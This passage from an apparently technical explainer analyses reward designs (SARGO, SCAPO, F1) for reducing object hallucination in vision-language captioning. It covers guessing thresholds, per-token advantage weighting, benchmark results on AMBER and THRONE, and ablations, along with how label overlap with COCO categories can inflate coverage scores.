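where Q, between 0 and 1, is the product of a length factor and a diversity factor. The length factor is 1 for any caption with at least 35% as many words as the original. If the original has 200 words, a caption keeps full credit down to 70 words, and at 35 words the factor is 0.29.

The diversity factor penalises repetition. The program calculates what share of a caption's words are distinct, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It divides each share by the corresponding share for the original caption, caps each result at 1 and multiplies the four results, so small drops in all four combine into a larger penalty. Because longer texts usually repeat more words, this factor may also discourage captions longer than the original. A model could therefore cut its captions by almost two-thirds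 without penalty but might lose points for extending them. Li and colleagues report no caption lengths, so it is unclear how far the captions shrank.

### A clean caption against a fuller one

Suppose an image has eight annotated objects and the untrained model's caption covered six of them. A new caption names four objects, all correctly. Coverage has fallen from 0.75 to 0.5, a relative loss of 1/3, so the coverage shortfall is 0.5 + 0.5 × √(1/3), or 0.79. Accuracy is perfect, but the gate cuts its credit by a third, leaving an accuracy shortfall of 0.33. With length and diversity at full credit, the reward is 0.395.

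Another caption names the original six objects and one that is absent. Its accuracy is 1 − 0.7/7 − 0.3, or 0.6, and its reward is 0.547. A reward of 1 − CHAIR_i ranks the two captions the other way:

| Objects in the caption | Accuracy shortfall | Coverage shortfall | SARGO reward | 1 − CHAIR_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.103 | 1.000 |
| 4 correct | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.395 | 1.000 |
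| 6 correct, 1 absent | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.547 | 0.857 |
| 6 correct | 0 | 0.50 | 0.646 | 1.000 |
| 7 correct, 1 absent | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.674 | 0.875 |
| 8 correct | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When Nguyen and colleagues trained InstructBLIP on the 1 − CHAIR_i reward, coverage fell to a fifth. Under SARGO's reward, a caption that names no objects receives zero reward because it loses all the coverage the original had.

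An F1 reward would also be higher for the fuller caption, at 0.80 against 0.67. The comparison with the original caption changes how likely another object must be before naming it raises the expected reward. For the clean caption with six objects, a correct seventh would raise the reward from 0.646 to 0.823 and an absent one would lower it to 0.547, so the object needs more than a 36% chance of being present. If the original had covered only two of the eight objects and the new caption named the same two, the threshold for a third would be 73%. With F1, the thresholds would be 43% for the six-object caption and 20% for the two-object one.

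SARGO's reward therefore permits the least guessing on images where the model finds the least, whereas F1 permits the most on those images. This is because SARGO measures a gain relative to everything the original missed, so one more object counts for little when the original missed a lot. SARGO's approach seems better if low coverage usually means that the image is hard to make out.

However, the program makes the flat deduction of 0.3 only once, so it discourages a second false object less than the first. Once the six-object caption contains a false object, the threshold for adding another object falls from 36% to 22%.

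### Dividing the reward among the words

Suppose a model writes "A man throws a frisbee to a dog, with a car behind them", and there is no car. If the caption's reward is below its group's average, GRPO lowers the probability of "dog" and "frisbee" as well as "car", because every token in the caption has the same advantage. Better captions that also contain "dog" partly offset this. But a small object that appears mainly in long captions will often appear alongside an error, and training can then teach the model to leave it out.

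Li and colleagues reduce this effect by having the model score each of its captions twice, first with only the image and the request, then with the object labels, background labels and human captions as well. The program divides each token's probability in the second pass by its probability in the first. A token that the extra information supports tends to have a ratio above 1.

Suppose the ratio is 2 for "dog" and 0.5 for "car", and the ratios in the caption have a geometric mean of 1. If the caption's advantage is positive, the program multiplies it by 2 for "dog" and by 0.5 for "car". If the advantage is negative, the program inverts the weights, so "dog" gets half the usual penalty and "car" gets double. The program limits the ratios to between 1/3 and 3, so one token's weight can be at most nine times another's. A correct word in a poor caption still becomes less likely, but by less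 than it would without the weights.

The weights apply only if the caption's total reward and its accuracy are both above the group average or both below it. An accurate caption can have a low total because it leaves things out. Penalising its least supported words would not fix that, so in such cases every token gets the same advantage. The model needs the labels and human captions only during training.

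### Results

These are the AMBER results for Qwen3-VL-4B. GRPO is the same reward without the token weights, and mDPO, OPA-DPO and SymMPO are preference-tuning methods that Li and colleagues ran for comparison. F1 combines the average precision and the average coverage:

| Training | CHAIR (%) | Captions with an absent object (%) | Coverage (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 60.8 | 74.2 | 82 |
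| GRPO | 7.2 | 46.4 | 71.5 | 81 |
| mDPO | 6.4 | 44.1 | 68.8 | 79 |
| OPA-DPO | 5.9 | 38.5 | 66.6 | 78 |
| SymMPO | 6.0 | 36.5 | 66.9 | 78 |
| SARGO | 3.9 | 36.7 | 76.2 | 85 |

Every method reduced hallucination, but only SARGO improved F1. More than a third of SARGO's captions still mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, about the same share as SymMPO's.

SARGO also lowered CHAIR on the other two models, from 7.8% to 4.7% on Qwen3-VL-8B and from 6.8% to 5.2% on Gemma3-4B, and raised coverage by about 1.5 points on both. Plain GRPO lowered coverage by half a point on Qwen3-VL-8B and raised it by almost a point on Gemma3-4B, so the reward preserved coverage reasonably well without the token weights. But plain GRPO did not reduce hallucination strongly. On Gemma3-4B, it lowered CHAIR only to 6.6%.

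The gains also extended beyond lists of objects. GPT-4o-mini compared Qwen3-VL-4B's descriptions with the dense annotations in Visual Genome and found hallucinations in 34.5% of the original model's sentences, 25.2% after GRPO and 13.7% after SARGO. Because this measure is the share of sentences with hallucinations, a vague sentence counts as correct.

Li and colleagues' own tests only partly support their explanation for the token weights. When they applied the weights only to captions with a positive advantage, and let every word in the other captions take the full penalty, AMBER coverage was 77.0%, higher than with the complete method. If the penalty on correct words in poor captions were the main cause of lost coverage, that version should have had lower coverage than the complete method. Protecting those words mainly reduced hallucination, with CHAIR falling from 5.2% to 3.9%. The extra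 reinforcement of well-supported words in good captions seems to have kept coverage up.

The weights also bring in information that plain GRPO never used, including human captions that mention things outside the 80 categories. But this information doesn't always help. When Li and colleagues gave GRPO a second training objective, which pulled the model's probabilities towards those it produced with the labels and captions, CHAIR on Qwen3-VL-4B rose to 9.6%, worse than before any training. They report a single figure for each setting, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

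### How preference tuning lost coverage

The three preference-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL-4B scored 5 to 8 points lower than the original model on coverage of AMBER's objects. None of their training objectives measures what a response leaves out. In *mDPO* (2024), some pairs contain the same response with two different images, so the model must use the image to tell which combination is better. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025), which introduced SymMPO, also uses contrasting images and gives each one its own preferred response. The paper acknowledges that SymMPO does less well at detailed image description and attributes this to the inexpensive way it builds the pairs.

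OPA-DPO is the method in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, where a model first trains on corrected answers and then on preference pairs. The original results for LLaVA-1.5 show which of the two steps reduced coverage on AMBER:

| Model and stage | Responses with an absent object (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 34.7 | 51.6 |
| 7B, after training on corrections | 23.2 | 52.8 |
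| 7B, after preference tuning | 11.6 | 47.9 |
| 13B, original | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| 13B, after training on corrections | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| 13B, after preference tuning | 12.8 | 48.3 |

Training on corrected answers reduced hallucination and slightly increased coverage. Preference tuning roughly halved the remaining hallucination but lowered coverage by 5 points in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one. The paper calls the resulting models "slightly conservative" and says they may omit ambiguous details.

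Li and colleagues ran the three methods with their original settings, which may not suit a newer model. *Beyond Saying Less* tested them on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with pairs built from that model's own responses. The original model had an F1 of 76.5% on AMBER. mDPO and SymMPO left it roughly unchanged, at 76.3% and 75.5%, while OPA-DPO lowered it to 67.8%.

### Scoring each clause separately

SARGO gives a caption one reward and then adjusts how much each word shares in it. The method in *Beyond Saying Less*, called SCAPO, gives every clause its own reward. A program splits the caption into clauses and checks the objects in each one:

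- a clause that names an absent object gets −1;
- a clause with no absent objects and at least one real object not mentioned before gets +1;
- a clause that only repeats real objects gets 0;
- a clause that names no object on the list gets −0.1.

That number is the advantage for each token in the clause, with no comparison between captions. A correct clause therefore becomes more likely even if the rest of the caption is full of errors, which SARGO's weights cannot achieve.

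The −0.1 penalty for clauses without objects discourages empty commentary and sets a threshold for guessing. An uncertain object in its own clause has an expected score of 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the object is present, and this is better than −0.1 if p exceeds 0.45. Unlike the thresholds for F1 and SARGO, this one is the same for every image. A second new object in the same clause earns nothing extra and could turn the +1 into −1, so the model scores best when it gives each object its own clause.

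The researchers compared this with rewards for whole captions. A reward that penalised only hallucination cut the share of false objects to 4%, but coverage fell sharply. An F1 reward raised coverage, but it also raised the share of false objects to 17%. That differs from the result on InstructBLIP, which made many more poor guesses that training could remove.

The original model averaged 41.6 separate facts in detailed descriptions. Plain GRPO cut this to 31.7, while SCAPO kept it at about the original level. On AMBER, SCAPO raised coverage from 64.0% to 73.2% but lowered CHAIR only from 4.9% to 4.8%, whereas SARGO mostly improved accuracy. The two methods started from different models, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had more room to gain coverage.

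### Removing parts of the reward

Li and colleagues retrained Qwen3-VL-4B without each part of the reward. The table includes coverage on Object HalBench, which uses COCO's categories, and scores on THRONE, another benchmark for hallucinated objects. Higher is better for every column except CHAIR:

| Reward | AMBER CHAIR (%) | AMBER coverage (%) | COCO coverage (%) | THRONE, majority | THRONE, unanimous |
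|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.0 | 74.2 | 75.7 | 74.2 | 81.2 |
| Full | 3.9 | 76.2 | 75.9 | 82.3 | 88.0 |
| Without length and diversity | 1.7 | 58.0 | 72.7 | 82.9 | 87.8 |
| Without the coverage term | 4.1 | 62.3 | 68.3 | 81.0 | 86.4 |
| Without the gate | 4.1 | 69.8 | 70.4 | 80.8 | 86.5 |
| Without the hallucination term | 5.6 | 77.2 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 85.8 |

Removing the coverage term lowered AMBER coverage by 14 points, and removing the gate lowered it by 6. The gate stops penalising a caption once it matches the original's coverage, so without the coverage term the model was not rewarded for finding anything new. CHAIR was 4.1% in both cases, so it did not show that one model had left out far more than the other.

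Without the hallucination term, AMBER CHAIR still fell from 8.0% to 5.6%. This may be because the token weights still favoured words that the labels and human captions supported. But the share of false objects on Object HalBench was 10.4%, no better than the untrained model's 10.3%.

Li and colleagues report that removing the length and diversity factors made the answers extremely short, with little useful content. Only 6.8% of the answers named an absent object on AMBER, and AMBER coverage fell to 58.0%. Coverage of COCO's 80 object categories fell by only 3 points. The coverage term, which counts only those categories, was still in force, and the model had apparently learned to name them and drop most other things. Li and colleagues removed both factors at once, so the test can't show whether keeping the length factor alone would have prevented this.

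### Why THRONE favoured the short answers

These stunted captions scored 82.9 on THRONE at majority agreement, slightly more than the captions from the full method and almost 9 points more than those from the untrained model. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) designed *THRONE* to avoid this sort of mistake by measuring recall as well as precision.

In the THRONE benchmark, a model describes 5,000 COCO images in detail. Three small language models then read each description without the image and answer whether it implies that an object from each of 80 categories is present. Each answers three wordings of the question, giving nine votes per category. The main version ignores a category for an image unless all nine votes agree. Li and colleagues also report scores based on a simple majority. THRONE avoids some of CHAIR's errors, such as counting the "customers" in a remark about an attractive shop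 display as people in the photograph. In a check against human judgements, 96% of the hallucinations THRONE reported were real, compared with 91% for CHAIR.

The program computes precision P and recall R for each category and combines them as

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

This formula gives precision more weight than recall. With a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.75, F0.5 is 0.79. If precision rises to 0.90 and recall drops to 0.55, F0.5 rises slightly to 0.80, while the ordinary F1 falls from 0.77 to 0.68. A model can therefore keep its score despite a large drop in recall if its precision improves by a smaller amount.

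The weighting is probably only part of the explanation, because recall on COCO's categories had hardly fallen. A short caption can name most of the COCO objects in a typical photograph, and THRONE gives no credit for anything else. Kaul and colleagues report a similar case with LRV, the model whose training data favoured short answers. Its descriptions had a median length of 103 characters, against 509 for LLaVA-1.5, but it had higher precision (78.4% against 69.9%) and slightly higher recall (58.8% against 56.4%), averaged over the categories.

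AMBER revealed the loss because its longer list includes natural features and parts of buildings. It is harder for a model to score well by naming a few objects when a benchmark has more categories, though AMBER too would miss the loss of colours, actions or positions. Wang and colleagues did not score these in free descriptions because they could not be sure that a model would mention them.

### Training labels and test categories

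SARGO's reward, Object HalBench and THRONE all use COCO's 80 categories. Even though the training and test images are different, this overlap can make a model look more thorough than it is. *Beyond Saying Less* measured the effect by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the clause-level method on two sets of labels for COCO images. One was COCO's own and the other was a list of 160 kinds of object that the model often mentioned. These are the coverage scores:

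| Training labels | COCO's categories (%) | The 160 categories (%) | AMBER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.3 | 50.5 | 64.0 |
| COCO | 78.8 | 52.0 | 66.1 |
| The 160 categories | 73.7 | 69.6 | 73.2 |

Training on COCO's labels raised coverage of COCO's categories by 14.5 points but barely changed coverage on the other two lists. Testing only on COCO's categories would therefore have greatly overstated the improvement. Training on the longer list raised coverage on all three, though the 160-category test favours that model, just as the COCO test favours the other. AMBER is the fairer comparison. On it, training on the longer list raised coverage by 9 points, compared with 2 points for training on COCO's labels.

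The longer list takes less human work to produce than it might seem, because a vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, labelled each kind of object as present or absent in each of 5,000 images. For each kind of object, people then checked 30 of the labels and revised the model's instructions until a new sample of 30 contained no errors. A sample of that size could contain no errors even if the error rate were as high as about 10%, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

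For SARGO, the overlap appears to matter less. Its coverage on Qwen3-VL-4B rose by 2 points on AMBER and only 0.2 points on Object HalBench, whereas a model that had merely learned COCO's list would be expected to show the reverse. The human captions and background labels behind the token weights may have helped, since they can support words such as "sand" or "fence" that the reward ignores. One of the published captions uses "road", "sidewalk", "pavement" and "paved surface" in two sentences about a street, which may be a side effect of those labels. AMBER is also not fully independent of the training data, because some of its photographs come from the COCO 2014 test set and so resemble the training images. Li and colleagues do not report separate AMBER coverage scores for objects inside and outside COCO's 80 categories, which would show how well SARGO preserved coverage of objects its reward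 didn't count.
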